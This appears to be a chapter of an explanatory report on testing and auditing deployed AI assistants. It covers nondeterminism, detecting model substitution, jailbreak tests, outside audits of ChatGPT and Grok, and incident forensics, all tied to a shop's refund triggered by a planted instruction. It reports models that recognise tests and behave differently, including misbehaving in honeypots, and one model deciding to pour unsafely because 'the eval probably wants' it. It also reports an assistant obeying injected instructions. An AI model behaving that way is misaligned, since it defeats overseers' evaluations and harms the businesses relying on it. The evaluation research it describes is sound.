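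Rounding can make a model give different replies to the same prompt. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues the reply from a different token. Users cannot control this because the batch size depends on how busy the server is.

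Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to run in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. In a speed trial on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. Results could still differ between hardware or software versions. The shop can't install the rewritten software on its provider's servers.

If an investigator resends the input behind the £90 refund of 3 March and the model refuses, that doesn't show that the record is false. If the model requests the refund one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of five reruns will reproduce it, and it takes 29 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. The experiment compared wording, not safety, so it gives no reason to think that busy servers cause more failures. But it does mean that a tester should report how often something happened in a stated number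 of runs.

### Changes at the provider

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) states that endpoints can drift without notice to users, citing *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The models of 2023 are now outdated, but one name can still cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch.

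Providers may also quantise a model (store its weights with fewer digits to save money) or train it further. A dishonest reseller might serve a cheaper model under the advertised name.

Gao and colleagues designed a statistical test for such differences. The tester needs a reference, either a copy of the model's published weights or replies collected earlier from the same endpoint. The test then works like this:

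1. Send the same prompts to the reference and to the endpoint, about ten times each.
2. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they match.
3. Average the matches for pairs of reference replies, for pairs of endpoint replies and for mixed pairs.
4. Calculate the distance: match within the reference + match within the endpoint − 2 × match in mixed pairs.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and see how often chance alone produces a distance as large.

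If reference replies match each other at 40% of positions, endpoint replies at 42% and mixed pairs at 35%, the distance is 0.12. Two samples from the same model would give a distance close to zero.

In simulations with 25 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting quantisation or a watermark, but it did much worse at detecting the mildest compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected some swaps only about three-quarters of the time. A provider that wants to save money has good reason to substitute a smaller model from the same family.

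Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and on one task its version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Every endpoint run by Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and states that nobody shared the research with it before publication.

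A flagged endpoint is different but not necessarily worse. On a set of coding tasks, the distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. The shop would still have to rerun its own tests to find out whether a change matters for refunds.

### What identity tests miss

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the same test to three harder cases, all "shadow APIs" (unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models). The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the replies in the sample.

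A provider might replace the model on only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. The distance in Gao and colleagues' measure is proportional to the square of the share replaced, so replacing the model on 5% of requests produces a four-hundredth of the distance that full replacement would. An auditor with a sample of 250 replies would probably miss it. At the shop, 5% is 1,000 conversations a day. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* therefore proposes that auditors also estimate the share replaced and identify the substitute from a list of candidates.

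A test can also wrongly flag an honest provider for substituting a model. Two companies can serve the same model with different software settings, and a test against a single reference may flag one of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) requires a false-alarm rate of no more than 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation, and the verdict must hold in at least 16 of 20 repeated calibrations. It also doesn't assume that an endpoint uses the requested temperature. An auditor who requests temperature 1 and gets replies generated at 0.7 could mistake the different setting for a different model.

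Providers can also try to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a test for quantisation, further training and full replacement, but it cites work showing that providers can escape audits by substituting models at random or by treating benchmark prompts differently. Prompts that resemble the shop's ordinary traffic are harder to single out. They are also more relevant, since Gao and colleagues found more differences with coding and instruction prompts than with Wikipedia passages.

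Since the shop has no copy of its provider's weights, it can only compare the endpoint's replies with its earlier ones. On the day of the attack test, it could save ten replies to each of 25 customer questions, then compare them with new replies every week. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get two or three false alarms a year; at 1%, about one every two years. An alarm would be a reason to repeat the refund tests. If there were no alarm, the shop still couldn't rule out a change in how the model treats planted instructions, because ordinary questions don't test that. It also would never learn whether it got the advertised model in the first place.

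### One model, several products

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks by attacking the model directly, without the classifiers it adds in production. Production can also include a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and limits for users the company knows or predicts are under 18. OpenAI did test behaviour towards young users with those protections in place. Two safety scores in the same document can therefore come from different configurations.

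*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the two products' system card, describes them as the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers. A dangerous request that fails on Fable might therefore succeed on Mythos. If a tester reported the result under the model's family name, readers would not know which product was tested.

Routing can also make the system tested differ from the system in use. A chatbot can switch between models without notifying the user, and a gateway, which forwards API requests to several providers, may use a fallback when its first choice is unavailable. *KBF* (2026), a study of 16 commercial endpoints, fixed the provider and turned off fallback routing when collecting its reference replies. Users of a public chatbot usually cannot control routing in this way.

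What an API test supports about the public chatbot depends on the result:

| Result through the API | What it supports about the public chatbot |
|---|---|
| The model gives a harmful reply | The model can produce it; only a transcript from the chatbot shows that users can get it |
| The model gives no harmful reply | Little, because the chatbot's instructions, memory or routing could still lead to one |
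| The model fails in 2% of runs | The chatbot's rate could be higher or lower |
| A new version fails less than the old one in the same test | The model has probably improved on these prompts; the chatbot may not have changed by as much |

The API's failure rate may be a reasonable upper limit on the chatbot's for weapons instructions, because the chatbot adds filters that screen for them. But the chatbot could fail more often on flattery or false beliefs that build up over weeks, because a stateless API request includes nothing from earlier weeks. Published audits that tested chatbots through an API are open to this objection.

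The shop's own case is easier because its test copy runs the real application code. Its testers should write to the assistant through a copy of the website. Some of their accounts should have a purchase history, since empty accounts may produce different inputs.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfect copy of the system in use can give a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models detect tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family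 the newest model scored highest.

A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83. Its best model was still worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because scores depend on the choice of questions and transcripts, as Li and colleagues found. Questions chosen for one model can work badly on another. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in ratings, and all the judges tended to see conversations written by Claude as real.

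Asking a model whether a conversation is a test introduces that possibility in the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore claim to measure only a model's ability to recognise tests, not whether it would consider the possibility unprompted. To study unprompted recognition, researchers usually search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that they were significantly more common in that model than in earlier ones.

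These counts are lower bounds because, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and outside researchers see only part of the reasoning of most commercial models.

Models are less likely to judge that they are being tested when a test is more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with traditional safety tests. On all three of its measures of test awareness, the rate in simulation was within 2.6 times the rate in production. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* reports, from OpenAI's release, that GPT-5.2 judged the existing tests to be tests 99.72% of the time, but simulated conversations only 5.12% of the time. It also wrongly judged 5.38% of real conversations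 to be tests.

That last figure is a useful baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also uses it as one, comparing how often the model mentions tests during safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The two rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Its developers think this behaviour may be useful, which is reasonable because a real attacker's message looks much like a tester's.

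### The dispute over behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The strongest evidence that some models do behave differently comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested but keep the task the same. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes work by Schoen and colleagues in which removing a model's reasoning about tests could increase its covert actions. When Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to steer it away from thoughts about being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some honeypots, which are tests that offer a tempting chance to do so.

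The effect was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also do so with real users.

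Other results suggest little or no effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Knecht and colleagues inserted and removed remarks about tests in the reasoning of open-weight models, the answers changed slightly at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had rates of compliance with requests that differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings.

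*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, gives mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of those where it didn't. This gap doesn't show that suspicion caused the caution, because the episodes were different and an obvious hazard may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. The paper reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right behaviour might be to refuse, decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

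Averages can hide the effect of a model's belief that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two such beliefs that most studies count together. When Qwen3-32B reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. If a sample contains both kinds of reasoning, their effects may cancel out. Editing the model's written reasoning would also change nothing if its behaviour depended on recognising the test without writing that down.

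The findings therefore disagree partly because they concern different models and different kinds of awareness. The intervention studies show that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior, but they don't give a correction factor that a tester could apply to another model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

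In a recent honeypot test, OpenAI planted a second, improper answer in the testing software around a set of hard hacking exercises. GPT-6 Astra never tried to take it, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post, objects that Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. Such reasoning, which OpenAI calls metagaming, doesn't prove that Astra recognised the trap, but the clean result could reflect either better behaviour or better recognition of the test. On 9 September OpenAI revised its system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

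The shop can easily make its tests harder for the model to recognise. A customer called "Test User" with order number 12345 is obviously invented, so the test customers should have ordinary names, plausible orders and some spelling mistakes. Replaying real customers' messages is better still. The testers could also run the same refund attack in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If the assistant grants the refund in 2% of the artificial conversations and 8% of the realistic ones, the shop should distrust any result from the artificial set. If the rates are equal, the signs of a test may not have affected the model, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

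### A record that another party can repeat

Someone checking the shop's finding of 12 wrong payments in 200 conversations can't expect to reproduce the same 12. But if the shop kept enough detail, they can run the same procedure and see whether the rate is similar.

| Part of the record | What the shop should keep |
|---|---|
| Model and route | Provider, endpoint, exact version name, any version code in the replies, fallback setting, date and time of every request |
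| Settings | Temperature, length limit, reasoning level and anything else sent with the request, including values left at their defaults |
| Full input | The system prompt, retrieved passages, tool descriptions, earlier messages and memory, exactly as the application sent them |
| Surrounding system | Versions of the application and filter, a copy of the retrieval store and test orders, and which safeguards were on |
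| Attacks | Every prompt and rewrite, the number of tries, the stopping rule, and failed or discarded runs |
| Output | Complete replies, tool requests, tool results, payments, filter decisions and any reasoning text that the provider returned |
| Grading | The rules, the grader's version and instructions, its error rates, human decisions and the code that calculated the rate |
| Identity sample | The 250 baseline replies, for comparison with the endpoint at the time of the repeat |

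The version name is only the provider's claim about which model it served. Version attestation, a verifiable and dated link between an output and the model that produced it, would be stronger evidence, but the shop can't create that link without the provider's help.

Suppose a second team repeats the test and finds 20 wrong payments in 200, or 10% instead of 6%. If every conversation were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 9 percentage points. The interval would be wider because conversations are grouped by planted instruction, so the two results don't conflict. If the second team finds 90 wrong payments, somebody should compare the two records line by line, starting with whether the order check was on. Large companies make configuration mistakes too. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests nearly three weeks after publication because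 it had misconfigured the original run.

The provider may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone questions the test. A second team could then no longer rerun the test, but it could still regrade the saved replies. Anthropic regraded Claude Opus 4.6's replies on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, after an improved check found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. It marked those answers wrong without rerunning the test, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

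## Outside tests and field observation of public chatbots

Outsiders who test a public chatbot rarely have records this good. They cannot choose the model's version, read the system prompt or see other people's conversations. They can pose as users, collect the chatbot's published output, or recruit people and watch them use it. Any of these methods can produce a headline percentage, and what that percentage means depends on the method.

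### Three invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts in the names of invented 13-year-olds in the US. One child was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs.

The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each child and spent up to two hours working through each list with the GPT-4o model, recording the screen. If ChatGPT suggested a next step that looked likely to produce something harmful, they accepted. If it refused a prompt, they gave an excuse, such as that the request was "for a presentation". They labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour.

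By that standard, 45 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful answer. ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan 65 minutes after one account was opened, and goodbye notes seven minutes later. These times depend on when the researchers asked, so they reveal little about how quickly the safeguards failed. The transcripts do show that in 2025 someone who had registered as a 13-year-old could get a suicide plan from ChatGPT. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported, in a story carried by Global News, that the chatbot typically gave warnings and then detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI responded that it was still working on how ChatGPT could "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations".

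The study's best-known figure, 53%, comes from a separate test through OpenAI's API, not from these accounts. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times, using a model chosen to match the chatbot's as closely as possible. They graded the 1,200 responses by hand, and a second researcher checked the labels. They judged 638 responses harmful. The rate was 44% for responses on suicide and self-harm, 50% for those on substance abuse and 66% for those on eating disorders. Only one of the 60 prompts mentions a 13-year-old, although several mention school or parents. The prompts behind many of the responses therefore gave little indication that the user was a child.

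All 638 harmful responses came from 36 prompts, which produced a harmful response 89% of the time on average. The other 24 prompts never did in 20 tries each. Repeating the prompts therefore added little information about how the model would handle other questions. If the 1,200 responses were independent, the 53% harmful response rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but grouping the responses by prompt widens it to between 11 and 13 points.

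Even the wider margin is valid only if the 60 prompts are a random sample of a larger set of questions, but the researchers wrote them to reflect what vulnerable teenagers might ask. One prompt requests a month-long diet that falls to zero calories a day, and another asks whether picking at skin delays healing. More questions like the second would probably have lowered the percentage. The choice of prompts also affects the report's comparison with an earlier CCDH study, which found harmful responses to 41% of eating disorder prompts in 2023. The two figures show a trend only if both studies used the same prompts and grading.

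The API also produced harmful answers to fewer prompts than the chatbot, 36 compared with 45, despite the 20 tries. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that the chatbot's system prompt may have made the model more compliant. But the researchers also argued with the chatbot when it refused, and each prompt there followed an earlier conversation. They could not tell from outside how much each factor contributed to the difference.

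None of this shows how many teenagers receive such answers. That number is a product of three others:

harmful answers to teenagers = questions teenagers ask × share on these dangerous topics × share of those answered harmfully

The test provides evidence only about the last factor, and only for the prompts it used. CCDH cites a survey in which 72% of US teenagers said they had used an AI companion, a category that typically includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. Another survey found that 43% of British respondents aged 9 to 17 had used ChatGPT. Neither survey describes what users ask chatbots about.

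### Counting Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children, often by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis, and it posted the results as public replies. Outsiders could therefore study what Grok had produced for real users, which they cannot do with private conversations.

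Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. They got the totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and estimated the sexualised share for *The New York Times*. CCDH made its own estimate. Bouchaud (2026) reports an earlier count by AI Forensics, a non-profit research organisation, in *Grok Unleashed*.

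| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of the images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Classifier | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One model to find women, another to find sexual content | OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini |
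| Check by people | 100 images | A selection | All images flagged as showing children |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The percentages are compatible. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and its definition covered anyone in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative. Their sample was 26 times as large as CCDH's, but sample size does not determine whether an image of someone in a bikini should count as sexualised.

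CCDH extrapolated its total from a sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised and that Grok had made about 4.6 million images in all. Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images, which gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images. The same calculation gives an estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children, based on 101 in the sample.

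If the sample was random, the margin of sampling error on the three million is only about 30,000. The classifier is a larger source of uncertainty. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that it had an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision and recall, so neither can be worked out from the score alone. Suppose the score applies to the sexualised label. If the classifier missed no sexualised images, about 9.5% of the images it flagged were false alarms, and the true total was about 2.7 million. If it raised no false alarms, it missed about 9.5% of the sexualised images, and the total was about 3.3 million. The possible error from the classifier is about ten times the sampling error, so the estimate of 3,002,712 is meaningful only to the nearest million.

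The sample is the weaker part of the estimate for images of children. It contained 101 such images, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the total. People checked every image the classifier flagged as showing a child, which should have removed most false positives. They could not correct for images the classifier missed, so the estimate may well be too low.

Bouchaud found fewer such images in a sample of the same size. Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or under, a group that includes 18-year-old adults. A manual review of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. The two studies covered different dates and used different definitions and classifiers, so their counts of 30 and 101 do not show that the problem tripled in a week. Both studies also had to rely on appearance to judge age.

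CCDH did not examine the requests behind the images, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. The total therefore includes pictures generated entirely from text as well as altered photographs of real people, and it may include swimwear pictures that people requested of themselves. It estimates how many images met the definition, but it does not show that there were three million victims or that all three million images were made without consent.

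Bouchaud also looked at requests. In one case, users replied to a teenager's photograph of herself by asking Grok to put her in a bikini and then in sexual poses, and Grok complied. In 97.5% of replies that mentioned Grok, the person replying was not the author of the original post. This makes it plausible that many of the sexualised images were made without consent, but the figure covers every kind of request to Grok, including ordinary questions. Checking a random sample of the sexualised images to see whose photograph was used and who asked for the change would give a better estimate.

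The samples also leave out everything that Grok made in private. CCDH's analysis covered only images shared publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). AI Forensics' update, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% on X by 13–14 January. By then X had limited image generation to paying users, so the drop could reflect better safeguards, different users or both. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity, and samples of public posts would not have included them.

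On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, though this figure does not measure how many people saw them. Publishing such an image can itself injure the person shown, whereas ChatGPT's answers to the invented teenagers would cause physical harm only if a real reader acted on them.

Sampling also depends on whether a platform allows it. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, from researching the problem. Musk sued CCDH in 2023, claiming that it broke the law by collecting data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

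### Trials with real users and real deployers

Structured trials can examine how a chatbot's answers affect the people who read them, as well as the answers themselves. The pilot of NIST's programme for this purpose, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), combined three kinds of evaluation. Model testing checks whether an application responds as it should to prepared prompts. Red teamers then try to make it fail, and in field testing people use it much as ordinary users would. Each stage tests the application differently, so a failure that appears in only one stage is informative.

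The shop could run a small version. Suppose the assistant misstates the returns period in 2% of its answers to prepared questions, and red teamers can make it do so in 60% of their attempts. The shop then recruits 200 customers and asks each to find out how to return an item. Six receive the wrong period. Two of them notice because the reply links to the current policy, and the other four believe the assistant.

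The link helps some customers but not most of those who need it, which neither the prepared questions nor the attacks could have shown. But six cases are too few to say how well the link works in general, and the 3% rate was measured among people the shop had told to ask about returns. Participants who know researchers are watching may also read more carefully than customers in a hurry.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with firms that specialise in testing them. A tester in that position can ask for the system prompt, the logs and an explanation of what the business considers a mistake. At the shop, the tester could find out early whether a goodwill refund on day 31 counts as a failure, while an outsider with a script would have to guess.

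Businesses that volunteer for such a pilot are probably more careful than those that don't. Their results can show which tests are practical and what testers need from the deployer, but averaging them would not give a failure rate for generative AI applications in general.

### What only usage data could show

The provider of a public chatbot can count things outsiders can't see. OpenAI could take a random sample of conversations from accounts it knows or predicts belong to minors, then estimate how many included questions about self-harm and what answers the chatbot gave. It could also check whether the same accounts were used again later. xAI could count the images Grok made in its app, the requests its filters blocked, and the requests that began with an uploaded photograph.

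| Evidence | Prevalence | Exposure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | A failure rate for the script's own prompts | None, because the users are invented | Content that could hurt someone who acted on it |
| Sample of public output | A rate and a total for public posts | Whether the posts were available, and sometimes how many people viewed them | Direct evidence where publication itself causes the injury |
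| Trial with recruited users | A rate for the tasks in the trial | What the participants saw and whether they believed it | Effects on participants during the trial and any follow-up |
| Provider's usage data | A rate across real conversations, including private ones | How many accounts received a harmful answer, and how often | Only what users later reveal |

A provider's count still depends on its classifier and its definition of failure, as CCDH's did, and the provider has a commercial reason to prefer a narrow definition. Independent researchers could check the count if they received the grading rules and a random sample of conversations with names removed, although private conversations about suicide would need strict protection even then.

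Even with complete logs, researchers could not tell whether a teenager followed a starvation diet. They would need interviews, medical records or a study that follows users over time. To tell whether the chatbot had an effect, they would also need a comparison group, because a teenager who asks a chatbot about extreme diets may already have an eating disorder.

### The argument over black-box audits

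Scripted tests and samples of public output both use black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that such access cannot support a rigorous audit. Their case has seven main premises:

1. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers choose by rule of thumb and miss failures that typical test sets do not trigger.
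2. Outsiders cannot examine components separately, for example to tell a filter's refusal from the model's.
3. The results depend on the questions asked, and a developer who knows the test can change the answers to those questions without removing the underlying flaw.
4. Explanations obtained from outside are unreliable, including those that a language model gives for its own answers.
5. Finding a failure reveals little about how to repair it. Training on the bad examples may leave the cause in place.
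6. More access fills these gaps. With the model's internals, auditors can run stronger attacks, look for what the model represents, and retrain it to bring out abilities that earlier training had suppressed. With outside-the-box access, for example to training data, they can trace a problem to its source.
7. Developers can provide this access without losing control of their models.

They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had and which methods they used, and that closer scrutiny requires more access. They also argue that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public or a regulator unwarranted confidence in the system.

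Black-box tests leave some inputs untried, so they cannot guarantee that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues accept that such tests can show that failures exist, and CCDH's transcripts did so. Access to a model's internals does not yet guarantee the absence of failures either. Casper and colleagues hope that a thorough understanding of a model's computations will one day provide evidence that a failure cannot occur, but they describe scaling up this analysis as an open challenge.

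In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If the auditor cannot tell from the model's internal state whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably cannot tailor its answers to that claim. That result would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model needs to keep track of what its user has said, so the auditor will usually find the information there. Its presence does not show that the model uses it to pander, so the auditor would have to go back to testing the answers.

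How much white-box access helps an attacker depends on the kind of model. With image classifiers, an attacker who has the model's internals can calculate how to change each pixel, and such attacks dominate the field. Text does not allow such small adjustments. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that human-written prompts are among the most effective attacks on language models, and Nasr and colleagues' competition later supported this. White-box methods are still useful because they produce different attacks, including strings of apparent nonsense that no person would think to try.

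No single level of access suits every audit, since the value of deeper access in Goyal and colleagues' experiments depended on the question being asked.

Casper and colleagues cite other industries as examples of how to keep audits secure. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules. AI auditors could likewise work at the developer's offices, or run their programs on its servers without receiving the weights. The security of the remote option is less certain, because some values an auditor might request could be enough to reconstruct parts of the model.

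*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) poses a less direct challenge by treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide evidence about the system that exists, whereas documents describe what its developer meant to build. Auditors can also use the same method on any kind of model, test situations that have not yet arisen, and avoid some of the security risks of deeper access. These points are compatible with Casper and colleagues' conclusion, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper goes too far in claiming that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice. CCDH's counts of 36 prompts through the API and 45 in the chatbot are a counterexample if the API result is taken to represent the product.

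Finding out how many teenagers received a harmful answer would have required deployment records, not model weights or more queries. Casper and colleagues put such records in their outside-the-box category. For questions of prevalence, the argument for access to these records is the strongest part of their case, even though most of their paper is about the model's internals.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) defend outside testing for a different reason. They argue that people outside the company find flaws but often have no safe or effective way to report them. They propose standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Legal protection would matter to groups that study X, given the lawsuit against CCDH. A standard report would record the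 model version and settings so the company could try to reproduce the failure.

If a shop's customer discovers that a sentence on a supplier's page can trigger a refund request, the shop can repair its own application. Every other business that uses the provider's model may have the same weakness but will not learn of it from a complaint sent to the shop. The shared system addresses this problem, which more access would not solve.

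## Records left after an incident

In mid-April, a bank asks the shop about a £90 refund that the assistant paid to a customer on 3 March. The customer's lamp had arrived on 3 January, 59 days earlier, and the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. The order check didn't stop the payment because it doesn't compare dates. To find out why the assistant requested the refund, the shop has to rely on artefacts, the records that a system leaves as it operates.

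### Four phases and three kinds of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide a forensic examination into four phases. Collection is finding and acquiring the evidence. Preservation keeps it in a state whose integrity someone can demonstrate later. In the analysis phase, examiners work out what happened and why, and in the reporting phase they explain the result to the people who have to act on it. What an examiner can do in each phase depends on access:

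| Phase | Provider (white-box) | Shop (grey-box) | Bank (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data, update history and any requests it has kept | Log, system prompt, retrieval store, tool records and settings | The payment record and anything the customer saved of the conversation |
| Preservation | Hashes and signs the weights and data, and keeps a copy of the version | Copies the store and settings, and exports the log before it expires | Keeps the transcript with its date and any version name |
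| Analysis | Compares versions and looks for training examples that could explain the behaviour | Lines up log entries and reruns saved inputs through the parts it controls | Sends similar messages to the assistant and studies the replies |
| Reporting | Can support a strong claim about the model, but must explain technical methods to non-specialists | Can explain part of what happened, and should state what it couldn't examine | Can describe behaviour, with little confidence about the cause |

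Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident involving a financial firm. Because no party has complete records, the firm's report combines its own reconstruction with the provider's findings and gives a confidence level for each claim.

Preserving a file that stays the same is fairly routine. Staff export the log and calculate its hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the file's contents. If anyone later changes a single figure, the formula will give a different hash. Staff then store the original, work on a copy, and keep a chain of custody, which is a written record of who held each item, when, and what they did to it.

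Other parts of a deployment keep changing. A copy of the retrieval store made in April shows what the suppliers' pages contained in April, so the shop needs the store's edit history to recover the March version. The model is a bigger problem because the shop never has a copy of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want version attestation to cover the model's version and configuration, the conditions under which the provider served it, and the state of the retrieval store. Without this attestation, anyone who tests the assistant in April has to assume that the same model requested the refund in March. The regulator in their example saves transcripts and version names, then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

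Some steps in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's workflow, which remains unvalidated, depend on techniques that are still immature, especially preservation with black-box access.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers try to collect the most short-lived evidence first, as RFC 3227, an internet guideline from 2002, advises. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems, from the most fleeting evidence to the most durable:

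| Order | Evidence | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips that run the model | The provider's servers may overwrite it within a single request |
| 2 | The assembled input, meaning everything the model received | Lost with the request unless the application copies it to the log |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool requests in transit | Available only if someone was already recording them |
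| 4 | Working memory of the application | Lost when the server restarts |
| 5 | Logs | Deleted after 30 days |
| 6 | Retrieval store | Changes whenever a supplier edits a page |
| 7 | Saved tool records and an agent's memory | The tool records are in the log and expire with it |
| 8 | Model weights | With the provider, for as long as it keeps that version |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the model's training | With the provider |

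The most short-lived evidence often exists only if somebody set up logging beforehand. The provider usually keeps the durable evidence at the bottom of the table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the first affected party to obtain.

This is true of faults inside the model, such as the poisoned training examples in their own incident, but less so of planted instructions, where the best evidence is the input that the shop's own application assembled. The order also depends on how a business configures its software. Saved tool records rank as more durable than the retrieval store, but the shop's tool records expire after 30 days, and its history of edits to the store lasts longer.

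If the bank had asked on 20 March, the shop would first have needed to stop the automatic deletion of the log. It could have written to the provider an hour later.

### What examiners have recovered

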